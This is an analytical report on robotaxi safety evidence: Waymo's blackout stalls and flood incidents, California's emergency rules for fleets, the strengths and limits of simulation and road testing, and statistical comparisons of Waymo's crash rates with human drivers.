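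Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, described the event to Fortune (2025) as an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Suspending service earlier would probably have helped, because fewer cars would have reached dark junctions. But the software also contributed, since its confirmation rule generated the requests. Waymo says it adopted the rule out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting it to its larger scale. The rule had worked for a small fleet but became a hazard as the fleet grew, and California's permit rules don't require new evidence when a fleet expands.

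Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre at Stanford University, points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats every car as a separate case. Someone needs to see the whole fleet on a map and decide the order in which to free the cars.

When a robotaxi cannot resolve a situation, stopping beside a kerb is a good response, but it is much worse for hundreds to stop in traffic lanes during an emergency. The San Francisco power outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so adding remote staff would not help every car. An earthquake could cause failed traffic lights, lost networks and damaged roads together. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over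 Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly.

After the outage, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so they would cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told city supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents. The software change should reduce requests in the next power cut, but it doesn't show that the company could handle a surge in requests from another cause. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars disrupted San Francisco traffic again, during the fireworks. KQED reported that a city supervisor had sent a letter of inquiry about the breakdown.

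### Flooded streets in Georgia and Texas

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets. Unlike the cars in San Francisco, which had stopped when they should have kept moving, these failed to stop when they should have, a problem Waymo also had with motorway construction zones.

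A car can enter a flooded street because its envelope has no limit on standing water, because it fails to detect the water, or because the checker lets the planner proceed anyway. Each fault needs a different repair, so an investigator has to identify which one occurred. Deep water is hard to detect because it can look much like a shallow puddle from the surface. Flood warnings, closure reports and maps of low-lying roads would help a car avoid water whose depth it cannot judge.

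Pausing the service enforces a weather limit even if the cars cannot recognise a flood, but people on dry streets lose their rides too. The pause also has to come early enough for the cars to reach higher ground, because a car parked on a low street may end up in rising water. Like a power cut, a storm can affect the whole local fleet. If the cars share the same software, a weakness that leads one of them into a flooded underpass could easily lead the next one in too.

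### Limits that California imposes from outside

Since 1 July 2026, California emergency officials have been able to restrict where a fleet may drive while its cars are on the road. An official sends the company an emergency geofencing message identifying a place by its address, junction or coordinates. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area, and the restriction lasts as long as the official specifies.

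The company must send its instruction within two minutes, but the limit doesn't cover how long the cars take to leave. The California DMV adopted this wording after commenters objected that an earlier draft went beyond the state law. In its public announcement, the department goes further, saying that no car may enter the area and any car already inside must leave. A company could meet the two-minute limit by sending its instruction in 90 seconds, even if one of its cars then sat in traffic inside the area for another twenty minutes. To judge whether the system works, a regulator needs to know both when the company sent the instruction and when the last car left.

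Once an emergency agency gives notice that it wants to send these messages, the company has 30 business days to provide the necessary details, so a fire department that waits for a disaster before giving notice may not be able to use the system in time.

California's 30-second limit covers both the emergency phone line and the voice link at the vehicle. In December, the dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes, 106 times the new limit. The staff who answer must know what is happening around the car. The company must also have remote staff who can immobilise it, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. But San Francisco's deputy fire chief told supervisors that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it themselves.

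The state sets standards for the remote staff too. A remote assistant needs a driving licence, and the company must train and certify them for each type of request. A remote driver also needs a state permit and a good driving record, and the company must assess the risk of fatigue. The company must explain how it assigns requests for remote assistance and how it decides how many people should be available to handle them.

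The rules set no minimum number of remote assistants per vehicle and no maximum time for answering a car's request. The 30-second limit applies only to calls from emergency officials, although both the hotline and the remote-assistance system were overloaded in December.

### What outsiders can check

Companies certify that they can meet the 30-second and two-minute limits, but the testing and deployment rules don't require them to report how long each call or instruction took. A certificate is therefore weak evidence of what happens during a real emergency.

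Reports of vehicle immobilizations come closest to filling the gap. Companies with deployed fleets file them quarterly, starting with the first full quarter after the rules took effect. For each case, the company states how long the car was stopped, how people moved it and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. It also reports whether several of its cars were stuck within 50 metres of one another, which would help reveal clusters like those in the blackout.

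The reports may still leave out most stalls. An immobilized car is one that stays put until someone retrieves it or drives it away, so a car that waits ten minutes for an answer from a remote assistant and then drives on may not count. If such cars don't count, companies could have left out more than 1,400 of the 1,500 stalls in December. But the reporting form includes cars moved by a remote assistant's command, so the department may interpret "immobilized" more broadly.

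Waymo has published little about its remote capacity that night. At a state hearing in January 2026, it acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed first responders but did not say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In March it declined to tell San Francisco supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase its capacity. It also withheld the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to SFCTA. KQED's figures of 70 operators and 3,000 vehicles give a national ratio but don't show how many operators were on duty during the blackout.

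The DMV can ask for records of any safety incident, so it may know more than the public does. A company submitting such data can redact what it justifies as confidential business information. Staffing plans might qualify, but response times, the number of assistants on duty in the busiest hour, and the time it takes to clear each emergency area would reveal little about how the software works. If companies had to publish those figures every quarter, a city could check whether remote support was keeping up with the fleet before the next blackout.

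## Testing in simulation, on tracks and under supervision

Before a company lets its cars drive alone, it can test them in five main ways. It can replay recorded drives, run the software in an interactive simulator, stage situations on a closed track, run the software without giving it control while a person drives, or send the car onto public roads with a safety driver. Each test leaves something out, which can make bad software look good.

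### Replaying recorded drives

In a replay test, engineers feed the software recordings from real cars, such as camera images, and note the path it would have chosen. They usually score that path by its distance from the one the human driver took. Replay tests cost little money to run and are repeatable, so they work well for checking whether a new version detects pedestrians that the old one missed.

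But the software's choices do not affect the recording. If the software drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, the next image still shows the road from the human driver's position. Replay therefore cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from mistakes, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. Replay can also penalise safe driving, for example by giving the software a poor score for waiting behind a stopped van that the human overtook.

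*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published replay and simulator results for seven planners. The planner that stayed closest to the human driver's path had the second-worst simulator score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between replay error and simulator score, where −1 would mean that a smaller replay error always went with a higher simulator score. The figures in its table give about −0.14 instead, but with only seven planners, neither value is distinguishable from chance.

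A better replay score checks whether the chosen path would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress. Across eight planners, one such score had a correlation of 0.90 with the simulator results. It still misranked some planners, including one that came third on replay but fifth in the simulator. Both scores come from benchmarks, so even a perfect correlation between them wouldn't show how the planners drive on a real street.

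### Interactive simulation

In an interactive simulator, the software drives a virtual car while the simulator computes what the car's sensors would detect next and how other road users would respond, so a mistake changes the situation the software then faces. Engineers can count collisions, traffic violations and unfinished routes in thousands of dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. Good results are evidence that the software can cope with the consequences of its own driving, at least in simulation.

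In some simulators, only the tested car reacts to other traffic. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the other vehicles follow paths recorded from real traffic, so their movements are realistic until the tested car does something that didn't happen in the recording. If it brakes early, the car behind may drive into it, even though a real driver would have slowed down.

Overall scores can also mislead. Under one common set of rules, running a red light and driving too slowly each multiply a route's score by 0.7. Wang and colleagues note that one planner scores 65.89 under these rules and 73.86 under a version that counts slow driving separately. In tests on *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway work zones, two planners' overall scores differed by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one drove more aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions. A reviewer therefore needs separate infraction counts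 as well as the total score.

### Closed tracks

On a closed track, engineers stage situations for a real car, often using dummies on low robotic platforms. They record whether the car hits a dummy, how much room it leaves and how hard it brakes. Unlike most simulations, a track test includes the car's actual sensors, brakes and tyres.

Passing a track test shows that this car, with this software, handled this situation on this surface. Engineers can stage only a few such cases in a day, usually with much less going on than on a city street. A company that chooses its own cases can also favour those it expects the car to pass.

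### Checking the simulator against a real car

Track and road tests are also a way to check the simulator. It can create false confidence if it is easier than reality, or false alarms if it produces failures a real car wouldn't have. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use these terms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving.

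Engineers can check a simulation by comparing its conditions with real ones, or by comparing how the system responds to each. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes both approaches in a study of simulated rain. For example, engineers could compare the size and density of the drops, or check whether the car stops detecting a pedestrian at the same distance in simulated and real rain. The second comparison is closer to what a safety reviewer needs to know, because an unrealistic image may not affect how the car drives, while a tiny timing error can turn a near miss into a collision.

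The most useful check is to run the same situations in the simulator and with a real car, then compare the verdicts. Suppose engineers do this for 100 situations:

| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator passes** | 85 | 3 |
| **Simulator fails** | 7 | 5 |

The verdicts agree 90% of the time, but the simulator missed three of the eight real failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting both missed failures and false alarms, and separating routine situations from those close to the pass mark.

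Only 61 of the 235 studies report measurements for more than one of sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Guidelines from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones, and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the conditions compared. A simulator that matches a car on dry roads at 20 miles an hour may be a poor guide to the same car at 50 in the rain. Engineers may also need to repeat some comparisons after they retrain the software or change a sensor.

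### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the software makes driving choices without carrying them out, and engineers compare those choices with what the human driver did. According to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tesla was the first company to explicitly propose using shadow mode on mass-produced cars to select useful data. A large customer fleet can encounter many situations that a small test fleet would miss.

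Shadow mode can show how often the software disagrees with human drivers and whether it detects objects quickly enough in live traffic. But real driving produces only one outcome for each situation. If the software would have pulled out at a junction and the driver waited, nobody finds out whether pulling out would have caused a crash, and the driver might have been wrong to wait. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) tries to work around this limit with simulation.

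In shadow mode, as in replay, the human driver keeps putting the car back in a reasonable position, so neither tests whether the software can recover from its own mistakes.

### Public roads with a safety driver

The car can drive itself in real traffic with a safety driver aboard. The company counts crashes, hard braking and disengagements (when the automated system stops driving and the safety driver takes over). Good results are evidence that the car and its safety driver are together safe enough to continue testing, but they are much weaker evidence that the car is safe without the driver.

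*Developing IncidentUI* (2023) quotes the California DMV's definition of a disengagement, which covers cases where the technology detects its own failure or where safe operation requires the driver to take over immediately. The second condition requires someone's judgment, so a nervous driver may take over ten times on a route where a relaxed one does so twice, even though the car drives identically.

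The counts also depend on where the cars drive and when their drivers take over. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the best company in California in 2019 had 76 disengagements per million miles, but the state's data didn't record the types of road. A company could improve its figure by moving its cars from the city centre to quiet suburbs. It could also tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns of this incentive to improve the disengagement rate instead of safety.

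Even when disengagements are reported honestly, a fall in them is hard to interpret, because the driver's alertness can change along with the software. Suppose an early version makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them, so there is one crash every 100,000 miles. A later version makes such a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has come to trust it and catches 90%. Disengagements have fallen by about 91%, but there is still one crash every 100,000 miles. If the company now removes the driver, it can expect a crash every 10,000 miles, which it could not have predicted from either the disengagement count or the crash count.

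*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, and 65,000 miles driven without them. Waymo used simulation to estimate what its cars would have done if the safety drivers had not taken over. Each simulation started from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data at the moment of takeover, then ran the same software for a few seconds. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved.

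The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and the simulations added another 29. Counting only the actual contacts would therefore have missed more than half the total. Over 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so the raw number of disengagements would have been a poor substitute. (Waymo counted every exit from automated driving, a broader definition than California's.)

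This is a much better use of supervised driving than a simple count, but it depends on Waymo's own model of human behaviour, which gives one response to each situation although real reaction times vary. Schwall and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, call such simulations informative but not definitive.

### Choosing and weighting scenarios

Engineers base simulation and track tests on scenarios, each of which describes a type of situation, such as a car cutting in from the next lane. They turn each scenario into many test cases by changing details such as the cars' speeds and the gap between them. Scenarios come from regulations, crash reports, recorded drives and expert knowledge, or from a program that searches for situations in which the car being tested fails.

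Searching for failures is a good way to find bugs, but the share of test cases that fail isn't a crash rate. Suppose a car crashes in 10% of test cases with a deer and 1% of those with a sudden cut-in. If it meets a deer like this every 100,000 miles and a cut-in like this every 1,000, it will hit a deer once in a million miles on average and another car once in 100,000. The cut-ins cause ten times as many crashes, even though the car is less likely to crash in each one.

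Engineers also need a pass criterion, preferably set before they see the results. They could require no collisions in any case where a competent driver could avoid one, which suits basic skills but doesn't produce a crash rate. They could also estimate the overall crash rate and compare it with a human benchmark. That comparison alone could let excellent motorway driving make up for a tendency to hit pedestrians, so it makes sense to use both criteria.

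### Estimating the rate of rare crashes

Serious crashes are so rare that most of the driving in an ordinary simulation is uneventful. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that it takes about 10 million runs to estimate the probability of an event that happens once in 1,000 runs to within a relative error of 1%.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. The estimated crash probability is:

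**p ≈ (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) C(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)**

Here n is the number of simulated trips, and C(xᵢ) is 1 if trip xᵢ ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. P(x) is the probability of trip x in real traffic, and Q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator. The weight w reduces the contribution of trips that are more common in the simulator than in real traffic.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in 5% of these cut-ins and at no other time. Its true crash rate is five per million trips. In 10,000 ordinary simulated trips, engineers would expect one cut-in and would probably see no crash. If they put a cut-in into half the trips, they would expect 5,000 cut-ins and about 250 crashes. They would then weight each crash by the real cut-in rate divided by the simulated rate, which is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 10,000,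 which is again five per million.

That estimate depends on the cut-in frequency being right. If dangerous cut-ins really happen on one trip in 2,000, the true rate is 25 crashes per million trips, and the estimate is five times too low. Running more simulations would make it look more precise without correcting it. The frequency can easily be wrong if it comes from human driving. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) reports a practitioner's concern that such data may not represent what an automated car will meet. For example, drivers might cut in more often in front of a robotaxi that leaves large gaps.

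The simulator can also focus testing on the wrong danger. Suppose the same car also crashes on one in 100,000 ordinary trips, perhaps because of a software bug. Its true rate is now about 15 per million. But the test has only 5,000 ordinary trips, so it will usually include none of these crashes, and the estimate will still be about five per million. If it does include one, that crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to roughly 200 per million. The method is correct on average over many tests, but any single test could mislead a reviewer. And if the simulator never produces a situation, such as a citywide power cut, weighting cannot account for it.

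### The Michigan behavioural assessment

In October 2026, a team based mainly at the University of Michigan published an assessment that applies both kinds of pass criterion. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which outside testers can use without knowing how a car's software works. *Part II* (2026) reports the results.

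The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving licence test. It covers 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic and responding to a pedestrian, with 33 to 99 cases for each. The researchers grade each case by how hard the car must brake to avoid a crash, and they leave out trivial and impossible cases. They run each case three times, and the car fails a skill if it collides even once.

Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 driving system, passed six of 14 skill tests in a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The six included following another car and obeying a traffic light. It failed the other eight by very different margins, crashing in 79% of runs with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk but in under 3% of unprotected left turns. Some of its passes are also questionable, because it overreacted in 81% of runs in which a car cut in, and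 braking too hard can cause a rear-end crash.

Liu and colleagues state 95% confidence in the skills a car passes, but this assumes that a car which passes one case will also pass very similar ones. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Their other test gives reason to doubt that assumption. At a small roundabout, Autoware got stuck while changing its planned path, but only when another car was in a particular position. Its developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it.

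The other test, the Driving Intelligence Test, uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate. Its simulated human drivers sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjust how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics. These drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. The match is reassuring, though some of it may come from the adjustment itself. The simulator then identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash at each dangerous moment and makes it behave badly more often.

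Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware had an estimated crash rate of 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. A traffic model that is wrong by a factor of three wouldn't change the conclusion about such a car, but it could easily change the conclusion about one that drives about as well as a person, which is the case regulators are more likely to face.

The researchers also gave Autoware the true position of every nearby object, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by failing to see something. They did the same on the track, where the software drove a real Lincoln among virtual cars. It crashed there too, which supports the simulation's results about its driving decisions, but neither test covered its sensors.

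A Tesla with Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5, using its own sensors on the same track, passed all ten cases, five with a dummy car turning left and five with a dummy child crossing the road. The researchers present this only as a demonstration. The Tesla was travelling at about 20 miles an hour. A car that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

### Deciding when testing is enough

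Companies have not agreed on when to stop testing. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each from a different company, in six countries. They spoke with each person for 45 to 75 minutes and grouped the answers by theme.

The practitioners described combining simulation, tests of the car's hardware, track tests and road driving, and returning to earlier tests as the software changed. They chose each test based on the evidence they needed. For example, a simulator may be enough to check a planned path, but it can't reveal a delay in the real braking hardware. One engineer reported that a model can behave differently after engineers adapt it to run on the car's computer. Results from the original model may therefore not apply to the version used in the car.

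None of the nine had a universal threshold for moving to the next stage. They relied on requirements, crash and success rates, scenario coverage, mileage targets, certification results and engineering judgement. Some said time and money also affected how much they tested. They had ways to collect more scenarios and make simulations more realistic, but no generally effective way to decide what is "safe enough".

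Nine people can't represent the whole industry, and seven of them were existing contacts or were found through them. The researchers also relied on the practitioners' accounts and did not inspect any company's tests. Still, the lack of a threshold matters for an evidence gate, because a team under pressure to launch can persuade itself that its existing results are sufficient. One engineering manager described a partial remedy, which is to set the requirements before a round of testing and judge the results against them.

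## How many miles are enough

A mileage target is the simplest threshold a regulator can set, and California's permits begin with one. The rarer an event is, the more miles it takes to measure how often it happens. A regulator can learn a lot from fifty thousand miles about how often a car blocks a lane, but almost nothing about how often it kills someone.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a car crashes at an average rate of r per mile, and every mile carries the same small, independent risk. The chance of driving n miles without a crash is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The 95% upper limit is the crash rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

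**e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n**

After 50,000 miles without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the crash rate is about 3/50,000, or one crash every 16,700 miles. The record is therefore decent evidence that the car crashes less than once every 10,000 miles on average, but it doesn't rule out an average of one crash every 20,000 miles.

Waymo puts the US average for human drivers at 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 300,000 miles. A car could complete California's 50,000 driverless miles without a crash and still be about 18 times as likely to crash as an average driver. A truck could complete 500,000 miles without a crash and still have an underlying rate of one crash every 167,000 miles.

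A regulator can learn more from a bad record than from a good one. At the human rate, 50,000 miles would produce 0.17 crashes on average, and three or more would happen by chance less than once in a thousand such tests. A regulator who sees three has a good reason to refuse the permit. The same distance is also enough to measure common faults. If a fleet's cars stall in traffic once every 1,000 miles, they will stall about 50 times, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 28%. But a mileage rule can't show that a car rarely has serious crashes.

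Real miles aren't independent, either. Cars that drive 50,000 miles on the same sixty blocks keep passing through the same junctions, and a power cut affects all the cars at once. If the developer changes the software halfway through, the total combines miles from two different systems. For these reasons, 3/n usually understates the uncertainty.

### Why deaths need so many miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

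The required mileage depends on the benchmark fatality rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would reduce the requirement from 275 million miles to 224 million. The 275 million figure also assumes that nobody dies. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million.

Many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A car with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have 2.4 deaths over that distance on average, and only a 9% chance of having none. Even a car ten times as safe as a human driver would fail about a quarter of the time.

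Kalra and Paddock therefore asked two further questions, about measuring a rate precisely and about proving an improvement:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
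| A 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance in the last row would give a fleet an 80% chance of proving the improvement if it is real. That distance rises steeply as the improvement shrinks, and a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles to prove. Larger improvements take far fewer miles. If a fleet's death rate were 80% below the human rate, 580 million miles would give it about an 87% chance of having few enough deaths to prove that it was safer than human drivers.

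Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, concluded more hopefully that fleets in California, the United States and China need miles "only in the millions" to meet a fatal-crash criterion. For Sweden, where fatal crashes are rarer, the figure was 1.9 billion miles. At the US death rate, "millions" has to mean hundreds of millions if the evidence is a record with no deaths, because an average driver would probably also drive five million miles without one.

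Another objection is that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list argues that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose their tests leave them 90% sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, with a 10% chance that it is three times the human rate. They should still be 90% sure after 50,000 miles without a death, and more than 99% sure after 100 million. This approach makes the requirement less daunting, but the result depends heavily on whether the original 90% was justified, and the contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

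### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has the largest driverless record with a published human comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

On its safety website, Waymo gives the percentage reduction for each kind of crash and the number of crashes avoided. The counts below are calculated from those figures and include crashes regardless of fault. Waymo plots its own confidence intervals on charts. The intervals in this table are approximate and are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact.

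| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

News reports often say that Waymo has 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes, figures that come from this table. The injury figure has barely changed as the miles have accumulated. The serious-crash figure was 92% in Waymo's update at about 170 million miles and 94% in its June 2026 update at 220 million. The 95% figure can easily shift by a few points because it is based on three crashes, and two more would have lowered it to 91%.

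Waymo's own researchers do this analysis. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues described the methods in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. Peer reviewers therefore checked the method but not each quarterly update. Waymo lets anyone download the mileage, the benchmarks and a list of its crashes, with the identifiers needed to find each one in federal records.

Its results vary by type of crash. Injury crashes with another vehicle at an intersection fell from an expected 404 to 15, and those with pedestrians from 93 to 7. Front-to-rear crashes fell only from 169 to 88, so they make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. In most of the serious ones, another driver probably hit the robotaxi. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint on federal crash reports from all operators, found that automated cars were hit from behind about eight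 times for every time they ran into the vehicle ahead. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. An automated car could cause some of these crashes by braking unpredictably, which is a good reason to count crashes regardless of fault.

### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's benchmark starts with police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary within a county, the calculation gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The resulting benchmark is 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. More than half of the 58 expected serious crashes therefore come from San Francisco. If San Francisco's benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction would still be about 93%.

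The calculation also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the second rate. The US has about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so a robotaxi fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 70% worse if compared with the crash rate. The mistake is easy to make because *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives its human baseline as 2.1 crashes per million miles.

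### Does the comparison hold up?

Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while a robotaxi company has to report even minor ones. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Comparing all of Waymo's reported collisions with police reports of human crashes would make the robotaxis look much worse than they are, so Waymo concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

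For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human benchmark, using a federal estimate that 32% of these crashes are not reported to police. That estimate is national and may not fit each city. Without the adjustment, the expected number of crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those are more likely to be too low than too high.

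Robotaxis also spend time driving with nobody inside to get hurt. Jang looked at driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 that met an objective severity threshold, such as an airbag deployment. Someone was injured in 28% of all these crashes, and in 44% of those where the car had passengers. For human drivers the figure was 66%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. This reply is strong because the reduction in airbag deployments is also 82%.

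A rough stress test combines the two problems. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion as Jang's figures, from 28% to 44%, there would be about 285 instead of 183. That is still about 59% below the unadjusted benchmark of 696. Both assumptions are probably too harsh, and only a much larger error would remove Waymo's advantage.

Time of day is harder to check. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't match the benchmark to the hours its cars drive. If its cars drive more at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it looks. Quartz (2026) overstated how closely the data match when it described the comparison as being with people driving "identical routes during the same timeframe".

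Waymo's cars are also newer than most, with better brakes and crash protection than older cars, but this explains little of the difference in injury claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to analyse insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in this analysis, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

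Great Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver would be a tougher comparison than the average driver. In simulation, Waymo has compared its software with an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. But it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### What the average hides

Waymo's total combines every software version that has driven without a human driver. Over a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so the total reflects recent versions more than old ones, but it could still hide a bad release. If an update tripled the injury-crash rate for five million miles, a little more than a week of driving, before engineers withdrew it, the fleet would have about seven extra injury crashes, and its overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. Waymo is right that dividing the data into smaller periods would weaken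 the statistics, but a good lifetime average can't show that the latest release is safe.

New cities have the same problem. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three places, but the evidence differs greatly between them:

| City | Expected serious crashes | Waymo | 95% upper limit, relative to the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10 | 0 | About 30% |
| Austin | 3.6 | 0 | About 85% |
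| Atlanta | 1.9 | 0 | About 160% |

Zero serious crashes in Los Angeles is good evidence that the cars have far fewer of them than human drivers do. Zero in Atlanta could also come from a fleet somewhat worse than human drivers, although Atlanta's injury and airbag figures suggest otherwise. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026, so the comparison leaves out most of its cities. It also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles, and snow, which hardly falls in the five areas compared.

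Waymo has now driven almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't claim to have proved that its cars cause fewer deaths. Their figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and it uses a national death rate that includes motorcycles, lorries and freeways. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it doesn't yet have enough miles to judge them separately. In the meantime it cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but the simulation covers only fatal crashes involving human drivers, and the software might cause deaths in other ways.

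### Independent checks and other companies

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads. They then used the damage and injuries described to judge which remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and counted 64 involving Waymo's driverless cars.

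The crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The 68% depends more on judgement, because the researchers had to decide which reports were serious enough for the police. If they had counted twice as many, the reduction would have been about 37%.

The IIHS results also varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures aren't directly comparable because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property, covers earlier years and doesn't use Waymo's location-weighted benchmark. IIHS used an independent method, but it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on company reports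 for the crashes.

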